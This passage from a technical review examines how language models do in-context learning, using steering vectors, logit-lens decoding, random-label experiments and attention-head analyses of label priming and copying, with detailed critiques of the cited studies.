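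Vectors for the past tense steered the model with over 90% accuracy, yet in base Llama they decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Across the models, on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in its task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation, not answers.

The vector for capitals is an average over many countries, so it isn't surprising that it doesn't decode to a particular capital. It could still have raised capital cities as a group, but it didn't. The vectors usually worked best in early layers, though, where the logit lens is least reliable. The only vector that partly decoded to relevant tokens was the one for naming a word's first letter. In base Llama, about 82% of its top tokens were task-relevant single characters, but they weren't the right letters for particular words, which is consistent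 with the vector priming the output format.

Nadaf then checked whether a tuned lens restricted to rescaling coordinates and adding an offset would recover the missing answers. In this analysis, he counted 14 pairs as steerable but not decodable, compared with 10 in the main one. Thirteen of the 14 stayed undecodable. The exception, first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

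The check was almost certain to come out as it did, because Nadaf trained the tuned lens to predict the final hidden state of runs without the vector. For capitals in base Llama, the logit lens peaked at 5.6% in the last layer, where it gives the model's actual output. So without the vector, the capital was rarely among the ten most likely next tokens. A lens that predicted the final state perfectly would also score 5.6%, as Nadaf's tuned lens did.

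The two success rates also measure different things. The lens succeeded only if it found the first token of the answer, whereas steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, of up to five tokens for capitals. Even with the vector added, the lens found capitals in base Llama at most 7.8% of the time. If that figure includes the last layer, most of the correct answers must have come after the first generated token. For first letters, a model could pass the steering test by repeating the input word, since every word contains its first letter. So the size of these gaps is weak evidence of whether the model has answers that a lens can't find.

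In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, however, adding the vector for object colours made the answer readable with the lens in later layers, raising the lens score from 1.2% to 91.8%. The words decoded from the vector itself were a poor guide to this effect.

Nadaf also trained a small neural network to find the answers in the hidden states, along with a control network trained on randomly shuffled answers. The comparison recovered five of the ten undecodable cases. On the colour task, the network put the right colour in its top ten for 82% to 88% of test examples, but the control network did so for 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a decoder could score well by listing them all, whatever the object was. This problem is worse with two labels, because any top-ten list that includes both always includes the right answer.

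### Different words, much the same effect

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained steering vectors instead of extracting them from prompts. They added one vector to each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training rewarded the model when its answer to a maths problem agreed with the majority of its own attempts, and did not use the correct answers. When they decoded the trained vectors, those in the later layers gave words such as "solve", "solution", "boxed" and "Therefore".

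They compared these with vectors trained on a different set of problems, using the correct answers. At the five depths they listed, the two sets had no top tokens in common. At 81% of the model's depth, for example, one set decoded to "Solution" and "solve" and the other to "simplify". Yet their effects overlapped heavily. On 500 test problems, the first set raised accuracy from 46.8% to 72.0% and the second raised it to 75.6%. Of the 172 problems that the unmodified model got wrong and at least one set fixed, both sets fixed 129.

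Vakada and colleagues say they do not treat the decoded tokens as proof of what each vector computes. Their results support that caution, because a reader with only the word lists might have expected two quite different interventions.

Another of their vectors, trained on questions about images, decoded in the final layer to digits, multiple-choice letters and a backslash, which are the symbols an answer could contain. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 61.6% to 65.4%. The decoded symbols are consistent with a vector that mainly improves the format of answers, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from format. That can be measured by checking the model's outputs. On a separate benchmark of diagrams, Vakada and colleagues found that part of the improvement came from the model giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

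### A readable answer that later steps can't use

Even a correct decoded word that belongs to the right query may play no part in the model's later computation. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond the Training Horizon* using small looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. The models had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next and name the last entity. Liang and colleagues moved the hidden state for an intermediate entity to a later position and tested whether the model could apply the next relation to it.

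In three-layer models trained on artificial tasks, a newly computed state scored 0.650 for the correct next step. After further passes through the layers, the entity was still the top decoded answer 96.9% of the time, but the next-step score had fallen to 0.038. Adding one particular direction to the old state restored the score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from a new state reduced it to 0.031. The decoded entity was therefore not enough to determine whether the model could continue the computation. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in large language models.

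The same models sometimes reached the right answer while the expected intermediate values were hard to decode. In one task, the model repeatedly multiplied a running value by a given number, added one and kept the remainder after division by 50. If the next multiplier is 10, the values 3 and 8 both give 31, so the model can answer correctly without distinguishing between them. A lens could then fail to decode either value.

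## Could the label words show only that the model knows which answers are allowed?

Knowing which answers are allowed (output-format priming) explains why the label words score higher than the rest of the vocabulary, and it may account for most of what demonstrations add on familiar tasks. It doesn't explain why the right label usually scores higher than the wrong one, because raising all the allowed labels' scores equally wouldn't change their order.

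### Random labels that barely hurt

The idea goes back to a behavioural experiment by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced every label with a random one from the task's own set. In the film prompt, "A warm and clever film" might then be labelled negative. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They scored each model both directly, by the probability of the label given the text, and in reverse, by the probability of the text given the label.

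Random labels from the task lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes lowered scores more. With direct scoring, models did another 5 to 16 points worse when the labels were random English words. Showing only the texts, or only the labels, was about as bad as showing no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the set of labels, the kind of text and the format, and that the model has already learned the link between text and label in training.

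Knowing which answers are allowed can't explain this result by itself, because the scoring compared only those answers. The model's answer was always the highest-scoring label in the task's set, so preferring an unrelated word couldn't lower its accuracy, and adding the same amount to every label's score would have changed nothing. The demonstrations must have changed how the labels ranked, perhaps by correcting a bias towards one of them or by making clear that the question was about sentiment. To beat guessing, the ranking also has to depend on the query. Random labels carry no information about which class is which, so the model must have learned that in training.

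The small losses are also less impressive than they look. Several of the directly scored models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The averages also include larger drops, such as nearly 14 points for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of financial sentences.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment and also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct label. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood on all nine tasks, by 0.51 on SST-2 and 0.80 on a news-topic dataset. Accuracy was less sensitive to the change. Random labels worsened the likelihoods of all the Falcon models on SST-2, but only one lost much accuracy. Some of the drop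 in likelihood may reflect lower confidence, which is appropriate when the examples are noisy. Even so, the predictions clearly depended on which label went with which text. The effect was stronger with more demonstrations and in larger models, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations and had only one model above 20 billion parameters.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

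Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split in-context learning into two abilities. Task recognition means identifying the task from the texts and the labels, without using the information about which label belongs to which text, and then applying what training taught the model. If a model does only this, then

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

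so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations makes no difference. Task learning means picking up the mapping from the pairs themselves.

To separate the two, they ran each of 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels, and arbitrary labels such as digits or "@". The template for the arbitrary labels gave no hint of the task. They noticed that even "0" tends to suggest "negative", so they reassigned the arbitrary labels to the classes for every prompt.

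The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones. Small models did poorly with arbitrary labels however many demonstrations they saw. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

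Task recognition in this sense combines output-format priming with task computation. The query is still on the right-hand side of the equation, so the model still has to judge it using what it already knows. Priming alone is also not enough when the labels are arbitrary, because a model that knew only that "@" and "#" were allowed would have to guess between them.

### How much of the gain comes from format

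Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tried to measure priming's share of the benefit. They gave four instruction-tuned models five demonstrations on nine classification datasets and compared each answer with the one the model gave without demonstrations. An answer could be outside the allowed set, allowed but in a form the scoring program didn't recognise, or usable. They then divided up the gain in accuracy. For $N$ queries, two of the parts are

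$$\text{label space} = \frac{\text{correct answers moved into the set} - \text{correct answers moved out}}{N}$$

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{wrong to right} - \text{right to wrong}}{N}$$

where discrimination counts only answers that were usable both times. The third part, for form, works like the first.

Most of the gain came from label space and form. Discrimination's contribution was unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Putting wrong labels in the demonstrations damaged discrimination but hardly changed how many answers became usable. In three of the four models, an instruction listing the allowed labels worked about as well as demonstrations. Adding demonstrations to that instruction barely helped ChatGPT and GPT-3. This is good evidence that priming is real, because the models got most of the benefit without seeing any labelled examples.

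This accounting overstates the contribution of format, though. Suppose a model first responds to 100 film reviews with rambling remarks, then, when given demonstrations, answers "positive" or "negative" and gets 90 right. Under the formula, all 90 count as gains from label space. Guessing would have given about 50, so the other 40 required some judgement of the reviews. Demonstrations can therefore mostly fix the format while the model still works out the answer.

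### Two scores for attention heads

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored every attention head in six open-weight models to find out which parts of a model do the priming. They used eight demonstrations on seven datasets, the six from the earlier work on decoded directions plus a second set of film reviews. They narrowed "task recognition" to identifying the set of label words, which is close to output-format priming.

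Let $a$ be the vector that a head adds to the hidden state at the last position. Let $P$ be the projection onto the span of the labels' unembedding vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. The recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in this span:

$$R = \lVert P a \rVert$$

The mapping score is

$$M = \frac{1}{R}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{y \neq \text{correct}} \big[(E_{\text{correct}} - E_{y}) \cdot a\big]$$

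The part in brackets is how much the head widens the gap between the correct label and a wrong one. Dividing by $R$ removes the effect of the head's strength and leaves only the direction in which it pushes.

Yang, Cho and Inoue also tried the simpler method of ranking heads by how much they raise the correct label's score. Most of the heads it found raised the wrong labels' scores too, and removing them didn't reduce the model to guessing among the labels. So a head whose output decodes to the right answer may not help the model choose it.

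The toy model illustrates what the two scores can and can't distinguish. Its labels, A and B, have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is correct half the time.

| What the head does | Output if A is right | Output if B is right | Recognition | Mapping, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes both labels | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 0 |
| Copies every label in a balanced prompt | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 0 |
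| Copies the last label, which is A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Copies the matching label | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Pushes the labels apart | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Pushes them apart very weakly | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The first two rows are identical, so a high recognition score can't distinguish priming from blind copying. It also doesn't rule out heads that choose the answer, since the fifth head scores as high as the first. The mapping score identifies heads whose output depends on the query's class, but matched copying and task computation both produce high scores. It can also rank a head with almost no influence first.

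### Removing the heads

For the ablations, they measured accuracy along with the share of predictions that fall within the label set. With predictions $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_m$ and label set $Y$,

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : \hat{y}_i \in Y\}$$

Accuracy can never exceed this share. In Llama3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads, about 31 of 1,024, cut the share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top 3% of mapping heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points but the share by only about 10. That moved the model towards guessing among the allowed labels, which would give an average accuracy of 40% on these datasets.

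The model can therefore keep the format while losing much of its ability to choose. It is harder to establish from these numbers whether the model can lose the format and keep its ability to choose. If it continues a review with "the", its answer counts as wrong even if it still ranks "positive" far above "negative". We would need the margin between the two label words to tell whether it can still choose.

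From the last position, recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels, while mapping heads attend mostly to the query. But in the three inference datasets, the query's template contains "True or false?" or "True or maybe or false?", so attention to the query can include attention to label words.

Recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads. Heads in the top 10% for induction ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition. For mapping, they averaged about 50%, the same as heads picked at random. But Yang, Cho and Inoue scored induction by how much attention a head gives to the demonstrations' label tokens, so the overlap mostly repeats the finding that recognition heads attend to labels. The score also doesn't distinguish heads that attend to all the labels from heads that attend mainly to those that match the query, as the heads that Gao and Gao traced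 do.

A head that attends to label tokens and writes label words may well be copying them. To separate copying from priming, one can change which labels the demonstrations show. Long and colleagues came close to this by drawing all the demonstrations from the query's own class, so the correct label was the only one shown. Blind copying would then always give the correct answer. Compared with random demonstrations, discrimination improved in Mistral and Llama 2 but got worse in ChatGPT and GPT-3. When all the demonstrations came from other classes, performance fell sharply. Mistral and Llama 2 therefore seem to have been biased toward whichever labels were shown, which goes beyond priming.

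### Scrambled reviews and digits as labels

Yang, Cho and Inoue next changed the prompts to disable one ability at a time. First they scrambled the characters of the demonstration texts but not the labels. Removing recognition heads still greatly reduced accuracy, while removing mapping heads now had little effect. They take this to mean that the prompt no longer contained a mapping to learn. But the query was still readable, so the model could have judged it and picked a label by the word's ordinary meaning. If scrambling had already pushed accuracy close to guessing, removing mapping heads could not have lowered it much further. The test is clearer evidence that priming doesn't need readable demonstrations.

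They then restored the texts and replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" with the digits 0 and 1. Removing the recognition heads they had found with ordinary labels had little effect. This counts against the simplest copying explanation, because a head that copied whatever token was in the label's place would matter as much for "0" as for "negative".

However, these heads also work with other words. Removing recognition heads chosen with "positive" and "negative" also hurt performance when the labels were "favourable" and "unfavourable". In the Llama models, heads chosen on SST-2 were vital on two inference datasets whose labels include "true" and "false". Heads that copy a word's meaning rather than its exact string would fit this pattern, as would heads that promote a broad range of judgement words. Presumably other heads take over when the answers are digits.

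Removing mapping heads hurt accuracy with digits much as it did with words. This is weaker evidence that the heads learn the new mapping from the prompt than it would otherwise be, because negative was always 0 and positive always 1, an association that Pan and colleagues had removed by randomising the labels. The mapping heads may instead apply associations learned in training, which would also explain why removing them raises accuracy when the demonstrations flip the labels.

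### Adding the outputs to prompts without demonstrations

The steering experiment gives the best evidence of how priming and computation are related. Yang, Cho and Inoue took the outputs of the top 3% of recognition heads at the last position, averaged each over 50 prompts with demonstrations, and summed the averages into one vector. Adding this vector at the middle layer on prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy to about the level the model reaches with demonstrations. A vector made from mapping heads helped much less.

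The comparison somewhat understates the mapping heads' effect, because averaging over 50 prompts cancels most of it but preserves the recognition heads' effect, which is more consistent across prompts.

The success of the recognition vector is more informative because every query shares the same vector. As in the toy model, such a vector can't contain the individual answers, so the choice between the labels must have come from elsewhere. It probably didn't come from blind copying, since these prompts had no demonstrations to copy from. On these tasks, the model seems able to judge the query without demonstrations, which fits the earlier finding that the classes are nearly as separable without them.

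In the two Qwen models, however, both kinds of vector worked equally well. Yang, Cho and Inoue point out that these models already scored above 20% without demonstrations, considerably more than the others, so they needed priming less. The ranking reversed when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, with most models producing better reviews with the mapping vector. That makes sense, because such a task has no short list of allowed answers for priming to supply.

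### Why priming matters most in late layers

In all six models, the recognition heads are deeper than the other two kinds. The table gives the average layer of the top 3% of each kind for five of the models.

| Model | Layers | Mapping heads | Induction heads | Recognition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 28 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
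| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 |
| Yi-34B | 60 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 |

Part of this gap may come from how the scores are calculated. The recognition score is a raw vector length, and later components of a transformer often write longer vectors, so late heads tend to score higher on it. The mapping score divides out the length.

A separate measurement supports this. Yang, Cho and Inoue applied the unembedding step to the hidden state after every layer. The correct label moved ahead of the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the highest-scoring label didn't overtake the highest-scoring unrelated token until much later. The first comparison is much easier because the correct label has only one to five rivals, so a slight early preference is enough to put it ahead. In the second, a label has to beat the rest of the vocabulary.

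When the logit lens shows label words near the top of the list in late layers, they may therefore be there only because of priming. The difference between their scores is more useful, but late layers can produce that difference too. Gao and Gao found that attention in the last six layers of Qwen3-4B directly contributed 0.66 nats of an average margin of 0.68.

This objection applies less to the singular vectors from Llama2-70B, because centring removes constant priming. On SST-2, "negative" also appears among them about a quarter of the way through the model, much earlier than the recognition heads in the table, which average between 79% and 89% of the way through their models.

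## When a label is copied, what decides which one?

When the labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar", small models choose mostly by comparing the query's class with each demonstration's class and copying the labels of the demonstrations that match. Their choice also depends on whether any label has occurred more than once and which label came last, though neither is related to the query. The evidence is less detailed for ordinary label words such as "positive". With these words, the answer depends heavily on attention heads that read the labels in the prompt, but those heads may do several different things.

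### Removing the heads that read the labels

Yang and colleagues measured this dependence in Llama2-70B. They ranked every head by its attention from the final colon to the demonstrations' label tokens, classed the top 10% as induction heads, and set their outputs to zero. They did the same with the top 10% of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and with an equal number of random heads. The prompts had eight demonstrations, and the accuracies are averages over the six datasets.

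| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.57% |
| Random heads | 79.13% |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% |
| Induction heads | 2.50% |

Removing random heads has almost no effect, so the collapse isn't a general effect of losing about 500 heads. Removing the induction heads also left separability and alignment almost unchanged in prompts without demonstrations, as we would expect if these heads mainly attend to demonstrations.

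The result shows that the answer depends on these heads, but it isn't evidence of blind copying. Blind copying would do no better than guessing, which scores about 39% on these datasets. The intact model scores twice that, so some part of it must use the query. The ablation doesn't show whether the removed heads include that part, because the top 10% can include both heads that copy only matching labels and heads that copy every label. As in the toy model, removing heads that only make every label more likely could lead the model to output an unrelated word, even if it could still choose between the labels.

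Something like this probably happened in Llama2-70B. Its accuracy of 2.50% is far below chance, so the model had mostly stopped answering with labels. Removing the induction heads also left the classes about as separable as before, although the alignment measures fell sharply.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, ran a narrower test on Llama 3 8B. They blocked only the attention from the final colon to the label tokens, and they counted the highest-scoring allowed label as the answer, which excluded unrelated words. Accuracy fell from 68.55% to about 58%, while blocking the same number of unimportant connections lowered it by 0.06 points. Guessing would have scored 32.5%, and the model scored about 51% without demonstrations. So with ordinary label words, the model kept most of its ability to choose when the final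 position could no longer attend directly to the labels. Blocking attention from that position to the words of the query lowered accuracy much more, by about 28 points.

Cho and colleagues also found that in Llama 3 70B, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to the labels didn't concentrate on the correct ones. These heads would tend to promote whichever label is most frequent. The heads that Yang and colleagues removed were therefore probably a mixture of heads that concentrate on the correct labels and heads that don't.

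The 33.11% for previous-token heads is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues think these heads help the model encode the meaning of the query, since removing them reduces separability even without demonstrations. But these heads also record what came before each token, and induction heads need that information. When *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, a small open model, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated synthetic sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. After random heads were removed instead, it was 4.40%. The starting accuracy was very low, but the direction of the effect fits the standard account of induction. The drop in Llama2-70B could therefore reflect damage to both understanding and copying.

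How researchers identify induction heads also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) scored heads by how well they match repeated text, which is closer to the original definition. In all three models it tested, removing those heads hurt performance with demonstrations less than removing function-vector heads did, the kind Todd and colleagues used to build function vectors. So the near-total collapse in Llama2-70B applies to heads that attend to labels, and may not apply to induction heads in the stricter sense.

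### The label and the class are stored separately

With arbitrary labels, the model has to get the answer from the prompt, which makes the copying easier to trace. Gao and Gao used such labels with the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have had no instruction tuning. Each prompt contains up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, and ends with a query and an arrow.

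Their account depends on how an attention head works internally. The head computes a search vector $q$ at the current position (usually called the query vector, though every position has one) and a key vector $k_j$ at each position $j$ it can attend to. The dot products of these vectors determine the attention weights $a_j$. Each position also has a value vector $v_j$, which determines what the head copies from it:

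$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = W \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Changing a key changes which positions the head attends to, and changing a value changes the information it takes from them.

Gao and Gao found that each label token holds both the label, which attention heads read through the values, and the class of the preceding sentence, which the heads read through the keys. To separate the two, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and patched the keys or values at the label tokens from one prompt into the other. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B in nats. The last two columns come from the eight heads that distinguish the classes most sharply.

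| Change to the prompt | Total effect on the margin | Through eight heads' values | Through eight heads' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| Replace it with another sentence of the same class | +0.08 | at most 0.06 either way | at most 0.06 either way |

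Effect sizes aren't comparable between rows, because the experiments used different sets of prompts. But the pattern across the columns shows that exchanging the labels acts through values, while changing a sentence's class acts through keys.

In any transformer, patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduces the full effect of exchanging the labels, so only narrower patches are informative. Patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. Three of the 72 groups of heads that share keys and values in those layers accounted for about half of it.

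For the changed sentence, the main text attributes −2.35 of the −2.87 nats to the keys in layers 21 to 29, but the table of effects lists the same figure under keys and values together. The separate results for the eight heads are therefore better evidence that the class acts through the keys, although they cover only a fifth of the total effect.

Replacing a sentence with a different one of the same sentiment hardly changed the answer on average. If the heads compared particular words or phrases, the answer should often have changed, so this result rules out that simpler kind of matching. The information that reaches the answer is mostly the sentence's class.

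Patching the values also tests whether a head's output depends on what it reads, which decoding can't do. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined this for heads that promote a name occurring twice in a sentence. It replaced the value vector at the name's first occurrence and left the tokens unchanged. The heads' effect should have followed the substituted name if they were copying, and stayed the same if they were only detecting that a name was repeated. The paper's conclusion that these heads copy is based on such interventions, not on what the heads decode to.

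### How the class gets to the label

In a demonstration, the label comes after the sentence, so attention has to carry the sentence's class forward to the label. Gao and Gao attribute this to about twenty heads in the middle layers. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them does no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

Cho and colleagues had earlier found a similar step with ordinary label words. In the models they studied, information about the text first collects at the colon before the label, and some heads then copy it to the label token. These heads behaved almost identically when the label was wrong. So if a prompt marks a good review "negative", the label token still receives information about a good review, and a later head can match on it.

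Such a lookup only works for classes the model can already recognise. Gao and Gao tried labels that depended on word parity, on the third letter of a word, or on rules about digits. The models never learned these from the demonstrations, and a linear readout at the final arrow couldn't recover the classes either. When the researchers added the class direction by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. They had to add it both at the labels of the query's class and at the query, so they were supplying the classification themselves. The experiment therefore shows only that the later steps can use a class once they have it.

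### Matching the query

In Qwen3-4B, two heads, in layers 22 and 23, write the query's class at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao replaced the query sentence with one of the other class, the model's margin fell by 1.33 nats. Patching in the outputs of these two heads alone reproduced 0.53 nats of the change, while random pairs from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05.

About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then compare that class with the classes stored at the labels. The direction that encodes the query's class is almost at right angles to the one that encodes class at the labels, so the readers use their own matrices to relate the two, rather than simply matching similar vectors.

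A simplified formula describes how much attention a reader pays to the matching labels. Suppose that $n$ of the $N$ labels match the query. Give each non-matching label a weight of 1 and each matching label a weight of $w$, and let $r$ be the combined weight of all other tokens. The share of attention on matching labels is then

$$m = \frac{n w}{n w + (N - n) + r}$$

For example, if six of twelve demonstrations match, with $w = 4$ and $r = 10$ (invented numbers), the six matching labels together get 24/40, or 60%, of the attention, and the other six get 15%. The head copies both labels, but it copies the right one four times as strongly.

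With $w$ and $r$ fitted separately for each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. It also predicted the share fairly well on prompts with only one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07. But it failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15 and it nearly always predicted too much attention to the matching labels. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which Gao and Gao can't yet explain. For example, one reader put 18% of its attention on them in total when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

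### Repetition and recency

Whether the readers copy anything depends partly on whether labels in the prompt repeat, regardless of class. Qwen3-4B produced the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A label that occurs only once is usually retrieved correctly if other labels in the prompt repeat, so the extra examples don't fully explain the improvement.

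Gao and Gao traced this to sixteen heads in the early layers that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same label. Their output contributes to a signal at the final arrow that reflects whether any label has repeated. Without the signal, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, where there is no label to copy. This would be like raising $r$ from 10 to 100 in the numerical example. The matching labels would then get about 18% of the attention and the others about 5%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the readers would copy much less of either label.

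As expected, adding the repeat signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the first token's score relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three readers. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The signal also slightly raised the scores of matching labels relative to the other labels. This account of the signal is incomplete, because the sixteen heads explain only about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeats, and only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the margin passes through the search vectors of the twenty strongest readers.

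Gao and Gao also trained tiny transformers from scratch on a similar task. When copying was always correct, the models learned the lookup but developed no repeat signal. When the label after a prompt without repeats was unpredictable, the signal appeared in all four runs that learned the task. This suggests that language models acquire the signal because most text contains no labelled examples, and copying after every arrow would usually be a mistake.

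The other cue is recency. The readers attend more to later labels, so by themselves they would favor whichever came last. Another group of 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lowers the score of the most recent label. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their averages, the margin rose by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), against 0.22 for random heads from the same layers. The model then preferred the last label. So the brakes lower the model's confidence in the right answer on average, but they also reduce the effect of the demonstrations' order. Reordering the demonstrations still moved the margin by more than a nat on half the prompts.

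A model can learn to copy labels without learning to pick the one that matches the query's class. Gao and Gao tested checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2, a family of open models. The 1-billion-parameter version copied repeated labels from the earliest checkpoint but never learned to pick the matching one. The 7-billion-parameter version did, but only after it had learned to copy repeated labels and not to copy when none repeated. Each measurement used only thirty prompts, so the exact timing is uncertain.

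### Many weak heads

Removing twenty readers from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats (95% interval 0.55 to 0.95), while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Gao and Gao selected the readers on one set of prompts and ran this test on another, which guards against picking heads that only seemed important by chance. But removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

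A single reader already distinguishes the classes to some extent, so a lack of information in each head doesn't explain why there are so many. Part of the reason is that no head writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But amplifying a few readers doesn't fully make up for losing the rest, as it should if strength were the only limitation. Removing seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. Quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of that, and increasing it eightfold made matters worse. The readers must therefore differ in what they contribute.

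Literal copying is similarly spread across many heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gave models a random sequence followed by an exact repeat and measured how much the first copy helped them predict the second. Five heads that behaved as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of this benefit. A larger group of heads, most of which had almost no effect on their own, accounted for nearly all of it.

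### Why the answer appears so late

Because the hidden state is a running sum, researchers can calculate how much each component adds directly to the margin. Gao and Gao did this for Qwen3-4B on prompts with twelve demonstrations, and the contributions added up to within about 0.05 nats of the model's actual margin. The average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

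The experiment in which the query changes class gives reason to doubt that the model chooses the label in the last six layers, even though these figures alone might suggest it does. The table compares what each band of attention layers writes directly with the effect of patching in the output of layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt and letting the later layers respond.

| Effect of changing the query's class | Change in the margin |
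|---|---|
| Whole prompt | −1.33 |
| Written directly by attention in layers 21–29 | −0.36 |
| Written directly by attention in layers 30–35 | −1.12 |
| Result of patching attention outputs in layers 21–29 | −1.10 |

Layers 21 to 29 write little of the answer in a form the output step can read, but changing what they write changes most of the answer. They collect label information at the final arrow, and later heads and MLPs turn it into label scores. A logit lens applied after layer 29 would therefore understate how much of the choice had already been made.

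The last six layers are a translation step, but their heads evidently do some matching too. Gao and Gao traced the two heads that encode the query's class and found that most of the heads' effect went through the search vectors of layers 24 to 29, but some went through those of layers 30 to 35.

The readers don't act only through late attention heads. Between a quarter and a third of the twenty readers' effect goes through those heads, about 40% goes through late MLPs, and the rest reaches the output directly. The heads' direct contributions were also a poor guide to the effect of removing them. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest contributions would worsen performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured effect was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero.

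### The same steps in other models

All three models store the label and the class separately and have groups of readers, but the later steps differ between models. The comparison below uses rare words as labels and a pair of prompts in which a sentence has switched class. The last row repeats the reader patch while holding the inputs of late attention heads and MLPs at their original values, which leaves only the readers' more direct effect.

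| Change in the margin | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Outputs of twenty readers patched | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
| The same, with late inputs held | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, most of the readers' effect disappears when the late layers can't respond to them. In Llama it doesn't, so the readers there affect the output without relying on the late layers to relay their effect. So although the last layers write the answer in Qwen, they needn't do so in other models.

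Llama is also less sensitive to repetition than Qwen. When no label repeated, Llama still answered with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. Llama's readers are also harder to detect. Removing twenty of them reduced performance by 0.56 nats with twelve demonstrations but had no detectable effect with six.

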